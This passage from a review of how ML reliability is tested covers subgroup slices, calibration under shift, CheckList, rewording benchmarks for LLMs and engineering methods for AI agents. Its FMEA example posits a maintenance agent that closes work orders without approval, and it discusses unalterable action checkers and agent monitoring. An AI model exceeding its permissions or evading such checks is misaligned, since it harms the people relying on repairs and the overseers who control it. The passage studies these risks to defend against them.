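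These searches can miss most weak slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a known weak slice. Their own method found the slice in 36% of cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Konforti and colleagues report better recovery of known biases than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but an unsuccessful search is still weak evidence that a model has no failing subgroup. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for medical images may also find groups that clinicians can't interpret. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices for another purpose, to decide which tests to run first after a change to a system built on language models.

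### The worst of many subgroups

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 20 subgroups, and a tester scores 50 items from each. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 points, so the scores will differ even though the model's true accuracy is the same in every subgroup. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 69%, and there is about a 71% chance that at least one subgroup scores 70% or less.

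Worst-group accuracy has this bias whenever the groups are small. A 36-point gap like the one for toxic comments is far too large for the bias to explain unless a group is tiny, but many reported gaps are nearer 10 points. Slice discovery increases the bias because an algorithm can try very many groupings and keeps those where errors happen to cluster.

The best remedy is to fix the subgroup's definition before scoring the model again on fresh data from that subgroup. In the example, 400 new items would give an expected score of 80%, with an interval of about plus or minus 4 points. Eyuboglu and colleagues, for example, find slices on validation data and evaluate them on test data. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) audits hidden subgroups more strictly, fixing the slices before the test and withholding the true group labels until the evaluation is over. Over five training runs, its classifiers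 averaged 76.3% (plus or minus 0.7 points) overall and 57.3% (plus or minus 1.3) on the worst group.

If new data are too expensive, the tester can shrink each score towards the overall average:

adjusted score = average + w × (score − average), with w = V / (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the subgroups' true accuracies. The tester estimates it by taking the variance of the observed scores and subtracting the variance expected from chance. In the example V is zero, so every adjusted score should be close to 80%. If true accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, w would be 0.44 and a score of 69% would become about 75%. Shrinkage reduces overall error across the subgroups, but it also makes a small subgroup with a real problem look better than it is, so it is a poor basis for declaring that subgroup safe.

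Corrected intervals account for the number of comparisons. For 20 subgroups, a simple correction replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with 3.02, so that all 20 intervals together have about a 95% chance of containing the true values. With 50 items per group, the interval around a score of 69% then widens from plus or minus 13 points to plus or minus 20, so the tester can rule out very little.

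### Why a small drop can mislead

A model's performance may drop only slightly on shifted data because it was already poor on the original data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, show this with models that predict where vehicles will go next. They re-split about 45,000 recorded driving scenes in three ways, each time holding back scenes that were extreme in one respect. One split holds back scenes with many irrelevant road users, and the researchers then delete those road users from the scenes. Another holds back the most safety-critical scenes, and the last holds back unusual road layouts.

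A naive predictor, included for comparison, received only the car's own past path, without the map or other road users. On the safety-critical scenes, its error in predicting the car's final position rose by 3%, while the error of Wayformer, a much larger model, rose by 11.5%. But the naive predictor's best guess out of six was still off by 11.3 metres on average, compared with 2.4 metres for Wayformer.

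Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores, both built from the ratio ρ = reference error / model error:

score = average over error measures of √(ρ on familiar scenes × ρ on held-back scenes)

For quality, the reference is the naive predictor. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split. Averaging over the three shifts gives these results, where higher is better:

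| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor is the most stable model but the least useful. AutoBot is the least stable, and its collision rate rose by 45% on the safety-critical scenes, from 2.2% to 3.2%. The higher rate was still less than half of Wayformer's 6.6%. Someone choosing a model for those scenes should care more about its collision rate there than about how much the rate rose.

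The stability score takes its reference from different scenes, so a change in difficulty can look like robustness. Koh and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with their wheat detectors. The naive predictor's high average comes entirely from the road-layout split, where the held-back roads were mostly simple and straight. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so they couldn't tell how much the scores vary between training runs.

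### Estimating performance without labels

After a model is deployed, it may take time to learn whether its predictions were correct. A music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, for example, has to wait weeks to see who does. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's current performance in the meantime, starting from older data with known outcomes.

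Their main point is that the same change in the data can have different causes. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may really be listening less, and more of them will leave. Or a database join may have failed and filled the activity column with zeros, so the subscribers are as loyal as before but the model's inputs are wrong. Importance weighting, a common method, estimates the model's performance on new data by giving more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. When behaviour really had changed, it estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. After a failed join, its error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

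Leest and colleagues handle the causes separately. They use the pipeline's own records, such as a log of failed joins, to reproduce each known fault in the old data. They then reweight the old records using only features that the faults have not touched, run the model and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. For accuracy, the estimate is

estimated accuracy = Σ wᵢ × 1[f(x̃ᵢ) = yᵢ] / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = P_now(aᵢ) / P_old(aᵢ)

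where x̃ᵢ is the old record with the fault added, aᵢ holds its unaffected features, and 1[...] is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. If students have gone from 50% of subscribers to 70%, each student's record gets a weight of 1.4 and every other record 0.6.

With simulated missing-data faults in the streaming data, the combined method's F1 estimates were off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best on the other datasets too, although assuming no change estimated F1 slightly better for loan defaults. These experiments assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly, and errors grew when some faults were missed.

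The method can also estimate how much a repair would help. In a twelve-week simulation, one failed join affected many subscribers but had little effect on the model, while a changed payment code had a much larger effect. An engineer who ranked the alerts by size would have started with the wrong repair. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their reweighting assumes that people with the same unaffected features still behave as they used to, so it cannot reproduce a concept shift.

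### Confidence under shift

Lower accuracy under shift is easier to manage if a model's confidence falls too, because people can then check the low-confidence predictions. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for a small classifier. On clean images, mean accuracy was 84% and expected calibration error (ECE) averaged less than 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Errors are understandable when cloud covers the whole scene, but the classifiers stayed so confident that having a person check their least confident predictions would not have caught most of the mistakes.

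Calibration on clean images also poorly predicted calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the rankings of 16 encoders on clean and cloudy images using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. At medium cloud severity, τ was 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy. Sixteen encoders are too few to estimate either value precisely, but agreement between the rankings fell as severity increased under all three corruptions.

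Shift can improve a model's calibration. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer image models are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. On Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which reduces calibration error in underconfident models and increases it in overconfident ones.

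The usual fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw class scores by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. On ordinary images it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But under severe corruption it left the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, 0.018 to 0.034 higher than with no correction. It could not offset the damage in the satellite tests either. A developer who recalibrates a model on clean data therefore has to test it again under the expected shift.

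Language models have the same problem when the language of the questions changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error of 0.14 when confidence comes from the models' own word probabilities, and 0.08 with a new method.

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, assess a single prediction by calculating how wrong the model's probabilities could be before its answer would change. One of their measures is Δ / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two highest joint probabilities of a class and the input. An unfamiliar input has a low joint probability with every class, so it gets a low score even when one class is far more probable than the others. On benchmark datasets, this approach could identify unreliable predictions better than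 standard uncertainty measures, with and without shift, and combining the two could do better still. The approach requires a classifier that models the inputs as well as the labels, and most image classifiers don't model the inputs.

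## The view that expected behaviour should be tested case by case

Even a score for a single subgroup is an average, so a model can score well while making unacceptable mistakes, such as labelling "The food is not poor" as a complaint. This kind of mistake is obvious without statistics. People who hold this view therefore write requirements specific enough that a model can violate one on a single input. For example, they would write "changing the customer's name must not change the rating" rather than "the model should be robust", which is too vague to test this way. Software engineers have long tested programs like this, checking outputs against requirements without looking at the code.

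The basic tool is the contrastive test, which uses matched inputs that differ in one respect. The tester takes an input, makes an altered copy and judges the model by how its output changes:

failure rate = pairs whose outputs break the expectation / all pairs

For the skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, a tester could erase the ink from each photograph and count the diagnoses that change. This takes little work because the tester doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses. Many language models generate text partly at random, so before testing one this way, the tester should measure how often its answer changes when the input stays the same.

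### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a procedure for language software in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*. The tester draws up a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
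- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output as it was, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Testers can generate test cases from templates. A program can fill in "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" from lists of ten negations, ten verbs and 20 things, producing 2,000 sentences that a model should classify as negative. A language model can suggest more words for each gap, and the tester then sorts the suggestions.

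In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on three commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with clearly positive or negative adjectives | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| One place name swapped for another | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
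| Negative sentence added | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| "The food is not poor" and similar | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

These rows were selected from tests with high failure rates, and they don't show how well the services work today. They are more useful when compared with held-out accuracy. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of held-out film-review sentences that contained a negation, but on the test in the last row, BERT failed 84.8% of cases and RoBERTa 7.2%. Someone comparing only their held-out scores would have thought they handled negation about equally well.

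### A test table for a triage model

A hypothetical model reads patients' messages and marks each one urgent or routine. It labels 900 of 1,000 held-out messages correctly, and its developers then run three more tests.

| Expectation | Type | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain emergencies such as "I can't breathe" are urgent | Minimum functionality | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| The label stays the same if a relative writes ("my husband has" for "I have") | Invariance | 500 | 150 | 30% |
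| Adding "and I have fainted twice" never lowers the urgency | Directional | 300 | 24 | 8% |

The held-out score did not reveal the second problem because relatives wrote only 40 of the 1,000 messages. The model got 26 of those right (65%) and 874 of the other 960 (91%), for a total of 900. In the invariance test, it was right on 455 of the 500 original messages (91%). After the rewriting, it was right on 325 (65%), because 140 right answers became wrong and 10 wrong ones became right. A separate held-out score for relatives would have used only those 40 messages, whereas a tester can write as many cases as they want for a contrastive test.

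Comparing accuracy before and after the change can miss inconsistency. If the model labelled 90% of the messages correctly in each version, its errors could fall on different messages, giving up to 20% of the pairs two different labels.

### Contrast sets

A model that marked every message urgent would pass the invariance test perfectly. Testers therefore also need small changes that should alter the answer, and Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts write them for ten datasets. In one, a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. If the sentence mentions two dogs, changing "two" to "three" makes it false. The experts worked without consulting a model's answers, so that the edits would not target the quirks of one model. (Adversarial examples do the opposite: an attacker looks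 for a change that alters the model's answer although the right answer stays the same.)

An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. On the photograph task, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was 30.1%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

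Greater difficulty explains only a small part of the models' losses on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues had team members answer items that others had edited, and people's scores fell by 0.4 points on the film reviews and by no more than 6.8 points on any of the four datasets tested. An edit took one to three minutes for most of the datasets, so a thousand new items would take experts roughly 17 to 50 hours.

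### Turning clinicians' experience into a test

When a model predicts risk from a patient's records, experts can state how the prediction should change as an input changes. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* to a model that used 23 features to predict whether a prostate cancer patient would be alive ten years after treatment. They surveyed five clinicians on how increasing each feature, with the others fixed, would affect survival. Where most agreed on a direction, the team discussed the feature with its main clinical collaborator. They arrived at nine features, including age, tumour stage and the blood marker PSA, for which an increase should never raise predicted survival.

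To test feature j, the researchers gave every patient in the test set the same value v for it and averaged the model's predictions f:

average prediction at v = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

The average should never rise as v increases. A model trained on 68,345 patients broke this rule for tumour stage, PSA and one grade of the cancer cells, even at values that many patients had. The researchers then trained a second model with the nine expectations built in, and its curves matched what the clinicians expected.

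Both models had an AUC of 0.77, meaning that each had a 77% chance of ranking a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who had died. The developers could not choose between the models by their held-out scores, a situation called underspecification, so they could follow the clinicians without losing accuracy. Constraints that contradicted clinical experience, however, did reduce performance.

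The test can miss unexpected behaviour, because an average can fall smoothly while the predictions for some patients rise. Drawing a curve for each patient would be a stricter test. The equal scores also don't prove the clinicians right about every feature. If doctors operated on advanced tumours only in unusually fit patients, a higher stage could accompany better survival in the records. Expecting worse survival at a higher stage would still be sensible for a model meant to inform the choice of treatment.

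### The worst case and what a certificate proves

A tester who has tried ten altered copies of an input can't be sure about the eleventh. The worst-case version of this view therefore covers a whole set of changes at once. Let S(x) be every altered copy of x that the tester allows, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The worst-case loss is the largest loss anywhere in the set:

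L(x) = max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

If ℓ again counts errors, L(x) is 0 only when the model is right on every member of S(x). Robust accuracy is the share of test items for which L(x) is 0.

Testing every permitted variation of an input is rarely practical. A ten-word sentence with three permitted synonyms for each word has 4¹⁰ versions, or more than a million. Testers can search for a version that the model gets wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so accuracy under attack may be higher than robust accuracy.

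A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change in a specified set alters the model's answer. The simplest case is a classifier that computes a score Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and answers yes if it is above zero. Changing every input by at most ε can move the score by at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. If the score is 2, Σ|wᵢ| is 30 and ε is 0.05, the score can move by at most 1.5, so it stays at or above 0.5 and the answer is still yes. For a deep network, an algorithm can compute similar bounds layer by layer. These bounds are often loose, so a failed attempt at certification doesn't show that a harmful change exists.

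A robustness certificate shows that a model's answer stays the same for one input under one set of changes. An answer that is stable under small pixel changes may still change if the image is rotated or comes from a new scanner, and the stable answer may itself be wrong. If the set includes changes that should alter the answer, giving the same answer for them is an error.

### Rewording questions for language models

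Users can put the same question to a language model in countless ways, and no certificate covers them all. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tests a sample of wordings instead. One language model reworded each problem and another discarded rewordings that changed the answer, which left about 20 per problem. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the open model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems in their original wording, 38.2% in every wording and 99.2% in at least one.

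The 38.2% looks alarming partly because a question counts only if the model also answers about 20 rewordings correctly. If each rewording independently had a 4.4% chance of turning a right answer wrong, the result would be almost the same (0.934 × 0.956²⁰ ≈ 0.38), and more rewordings would lower it further. Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, but much of this is arithmetic. Rewording also corrects some wrong answers, and a model that is usually right has few of those to offset the right answers it loses. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) concludes that a lower score on reworded questions doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the originals.

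The eight models in that experiment were fairly small. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) included OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 98% of 100 school problems as written. Its score, weighted towards the largest changes, was 96.5% on paraphrases and 98.9% on text with typing errors. It did far worse when the change should have altered its response. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini and two other commercial models pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer.

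Later models withstand much stranger changes. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, reversed the words of competition mathematics problems or wrote them in zigzags, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. With more natural rewording, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. Frontier models can still fail: *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports drops on altered olympiad-style problems, though as selected examples, which show that such failures exist and not how common they are. (Paraphrase tests on agents belong with the engineering view, since an agent's results also vary from run to run.)

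### Changing the order of the answers

In a multiple-choice test, moving the right answer from A to C should not affect a model's accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the right answer in the same position for every question, repeated the test for each of the four positions, and calculated the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The table shows these gaps in percentage points, with the models' extended reasoning modes switched off.

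| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Larger models usually had smaller gaps, and models in reasoning mode had almost none. The Chinese result for GPT-5.2 shows that a model that passes a test in English may not pass it in other languages. A very easy test can also hide the problem. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

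These gaps are differences between averages, so they don't show changes in individual answers that cancel out. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), open models trained for an image task kept the same answer when the options were shuffled in only 66% to 80% of cases, although they showed no sign of having memorised the original order. The newer GPT-6 Luna was 1.1 to 1.5 points more accurate in the original order. Sensitivity to how options are presented can matter in use. When *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the false-alarm rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, fell from 97% to 33% on one content-moderation test.

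### Changing the numbers

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were small, cut accuracy by up to 65%, often because models subtracted those five from the total. The researchers hypothesised that language models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

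In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran the main test on 20 of the open models. They treated the 50 versions of a problem as related, for the same reason that Miller grouped questions about one passage. Only eight models then showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for about half of the remaining cases. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's drop on the main test was negligible. The general claim about reasoning has held up even less well, since the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested later solved nine open conjectures. Golsefid's results suggest that models have become better at handling irrelevant clauses. On the same 100 problems with irrelevant sentences added, o4-mini scored 96.6%, while the older GPT-4o-mini scored 68.3%.

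### Who imagines the tests, and who decides what counts as the same

One objection is that testers only test what they can imagine. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with a list of capabilities 5.5, and those who also had templates 6.2. A Microsoft team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many new bugs in a service that it had already tested extensively. A good list clearly helps people think of more cases, but it is also limited by what its writers could imagine. Gardner and colleagues accept that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't confirm that a model is free of faults, and the same is true of any finite set of cases. Teams can add a test for each failure that users report, but only after someone has encountered it.

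A harder problem is who decides that two inputs should get the same treatment. Few people would object to the rule about customers' names, but the triage rule about relatives is more doubtful. A nurse might point out that a patient who can't write the message himself may be sicker, in which case some of the 150 "failures" would be correct responses.

When language models write the tests, they often also decide what behaviour to expect. Golsefid's automatic checks rejected 21% of the generated cases. Thakur and colleagues did not compare their checking model's decisions with human judgement. When they changed which models wrote, checked and graded the rewordings, the average share of problems on which rewording turned a right answer wrong fell from 46% to as little as 34%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

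People who know the task should therefore judge a sample of the pairs before anyone runs the model. If they reject 10% of the pairs, reasonable changes could account for most of a 12% failure rate, but only about a third of a 30% rate.

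## The view that reliability must be measured as engineers measure it

People who hold the engineering view assess the whole system in use, including its data, tools, permissions and human users. A triage model could pass every test its developers think of and still fail in a hospital because other software cuts off long messages before they reach it, or because nurses stop checking its labels. On this view, reliability is also separate from average success, because two systems that each complete 80% of their tasks can differ in how predictably they fail and how much harm their failures do.

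Engineers traditionally express reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a stated period. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the methods built on this definition to AI. In one of its examples, an assistant for maintenance technicians retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part seems to have worked on its own, so testing only the language model would probably have missed the problem.

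### What a claim of reliability must specify

The claim "the assistant is 99% reliable" is too vague to check. Pan and colleagues want any such claim to come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They draw these three requirements as the corners of a triangle.

The definition of failure covers wrong results and right results reached in unacceptable ways, such as by opening a private file without permission. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. That is sensible for a maintenance assistant, but the definition then needs to limit how often the assistant does this, because an assistant that passed every question to a person would never fail.

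The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim should hold. For the assistant, it might cover trained technicians at one plant who ask about pumps in English. A contractor who asks in Polish is outside the envelope, so the 99% figure does not apply to the answer he gets.

The evidence comes from tests before release and from records of use, and it applies only to the configuration that produced it. If the developers change the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, they have to document the change and retest whatever it could affect. This rule is demanding for software that changes every week, and even more so for a system that can modify itself, since Pan and colleagues would treat every change the system keeps as a new version.

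In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful than Pan and colleagues that an AI agent's operating conditions and failures can be fully written down. An agent may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and people disagree about whether a correct result reached by an unsafe route is a failure. They therefore propose measuring agents' behaviour now and working out the formal definitions alongside. This suits the developer of a general-purpose agent, who probably can't write a usable envelope in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues' position suits a plant manager with one assistant, who can.

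### Failure mode and effects analysis of one system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way to work out on paper how a system could fail before it does. A team lists the system's parts and the connections between them. For each one, the team asks how it could fail, what could cause the failure, what would follow, how people would notice, and what would prevent the failure or limit the damage.

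In their version, Pan and colleagues look for AI failures at four levels. The lowest covers technical components, such as the model or the document search. The second is the loop in which an agent acts, checks the result and decides what to do next. The third is the agent's conduct, such as whether it stayed within its permissions, and the fourth is how several agents and their human overseers work together.

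Suppose that the maintenance assistant can also open and close work orders. Part of its analysis might look like this.

| Failure | Likely cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It retrieves an outdated procedure | Old versions remain in the archive | A technician uses the wrong setting | The cited version is not the current one | Search only current versions and show the date |
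| It gives a step that no manual contains | The model fills a gap | A technician acts on an invention | The step has no source | Require a source for each step, or refer the question to an engineer |
| It orders the same part twice | A tool times out and the assistant tries again | Wasted money | More tool errors and longer runs | Limit retries and look for an existing order |
| It closes a work order without approval | It has more permissions than it needs | An unrepaired pump goes back into service | It attempts an action outside its task | Block the action until a person confirms it |

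The team then has to decide which rows to deal with first. A simple measure is

risk = P(failure) × average severity when the failure happens

Suppose a duplicate order happens once in 100 requests and costs €50, an average of €0.50 per request. A wrongly closed work order happens once in 20,000 requests and costs €200,000, an average of €10 per request. A team that ranked the rows by frequency would start with the duplicate orders, although the wrongly closed work orders cost 20 times as much per request. A team that has tested only a few hundred requests can only guess at the rate of one in 20,000, and would be wise to use a pessimistic estimate for a failure this serious.

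For the last row, telling the assistant in its prompt to ask for approval is not enough. Pan and colleagues want a separate program, which the agent can't alter or switch off, to check each action before it takes effect. They would instruct an agent in as much detail as they would a junior operator, but give it no more access than they would give untrusted software.

People often use a second AI agent to check the first, but it is easy to overestimate how many errors this catches. If each agent independently missed 10% of errors, only 1% would get past both. However, Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the share that gets past both could be much closer to 10%.

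Engineers also use the finished table to plan tests. Ordinary requests may rarely cause the failures it lists, so engineers provoke them with accelerated tests. For example, the engineers can send far more requests than the system would normally get, plant outdated pages in the archive, or make tools time out. These tests show whether the controls work, but not how often the failures will happen in normal use, because the engineers chose how often to provoke them.

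### Monitoring and the reliability case

An FMEA includes only failures that the team thought of, and CheckList has the same weakness. Engineers therefore keep monitoring the system after release. For an agent, this means recording its tool calls, the actions that controls blocked, the answers that people overruled, and how much the agent was used. Ten unsafe tool calls in a month would be alarming if the agent made 1,000 calls, but much less so if it made a million.

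Self-driving cars show why the amount of use matters. Companies that test them on California's roads report disengagements, the occasions on which a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019, using the model

expected events in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where α sets a company's starting rate and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of that rate. The intervals in the table follow from their estimates of β and its standard error.

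| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000. Cruise and Pony AI were improving, which engineers call reliability growth. Waymo may have been improving too, but its monthly figures varied about twice as much as a simple chance model predicts. Once Pan and colleagues widened the standard error to account for this, the trend was indistinguishable from no change. The data are too old to describe today's cars. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a car can behave hazardously without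 anyone taking over.

Monitoring is of little use unless the team has agreed how to respond to the results. A revalidation trigger is an event that sends a system back for testing. For the assistant, triggers would include a new model version, a changed tool, or a rise in the share of answers that technicians reject. Teams have to set the threshold for such a rise by weighing the disruption from false alarms against the harm from noticing a problem late. A repair is also a trigger, because the team needs to compare the failure rate before and after it to see whether it worked.

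All of this goes into a reliability case, a written argument that a system is dependable enough for a particular use. The table uses Pan and colleagues' headings, with invented entries for the assistant.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Find the current procedure for a pump and draft work orders |
| Operating envelope | Trained technicians at one plant, questions in English, manuals from the plant's archive |
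| Definition of failure | A wrong or outdated step, an invented source, or an action without the required approval |
| Measures | Failures per 1,000 requests at each level of severity |
| Tests | 400 past requests, reworded requests, planted outdated pages, tool timeouts |
| Monitoring | Weekly review of 50 answers and a record of every blocked action |
| Limits and renewal | No evidence for contractors or other languages; retest after any change to the model, prompt, archive or tools |

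Pan and colleagues advise writing the case before giving a system more autonomy, and limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms. The advice is sound, but the evidence for it comes mostly from older technology. Their worked examples are the self-driving cars, an image classifier under attack and a simulated perception system, none of which is a language agent. They acknowledge that there are hardly any field records yet that show both agents' failures and how much the agents were used, so nobody can say how much these methods reduce agents' failures. A long document full of test results can also look convincing when the tests were easy, so someone other than its writers should review it.

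### Two agents with the same average

A classifier usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but an agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next.

One way to measure this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task. If pₜ is its chance of success on task t and there are T tasks,

pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ

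Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the sum if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time.

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of completing any given task.

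| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Success on at least one of five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent A is easier to work with if its user can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person. Agent B might fail anywhere, so every result needs checking. But if checking is easy and failed attempts do no harm, Agent B is the better choice. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests could run it up to five times and almost always get working code. An airline couldn't do the same with refunds, because a wrong refund would go out before the agent could try again.

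Testers don't know pₜ and have to estimate it from a few runs, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. With K runs per task, the measured value is on average

C + (1 − C)/K

For Agent B and five runs, this comes to 0.36 + 0.64/5, or 0.488. The measured value is too high because five runs won't always give four successes and one failure. Agent B will succeed in all five runs on about a third of the tasks, and those tasks then look perfectly consistent. A tester can remove the bias by computing (K × measured C − 1)/(K − 1), which brings 0.488 back to 0.36.

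### Four dimensions of an agent's reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues derived from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure the four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1 (higher is better).

The researchers measure consistency in an agent's steps as well as its outcomes. They compare how often the agent uses each type of action on repeated runs, and then the order of the actions. Another metric measures how consistently the agent uses resources such as money and time. It is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of resource use divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is 0.61. The overall consistency score is the mean of the scores for outcomes, steps and resources.

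Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

The researchers compute this ratio for tool faults, changes to data and tool formats, and reworded instructions, and average the three results. Like the stability score for vehicle predictors, the ratio means little without the original accuracy.

Predictability concerns whether an agent's confidence is a useful guide to its success. After each task, the agent gives a probability c that it succeeded, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The main score is

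predictability = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cₜ − yₜ)²

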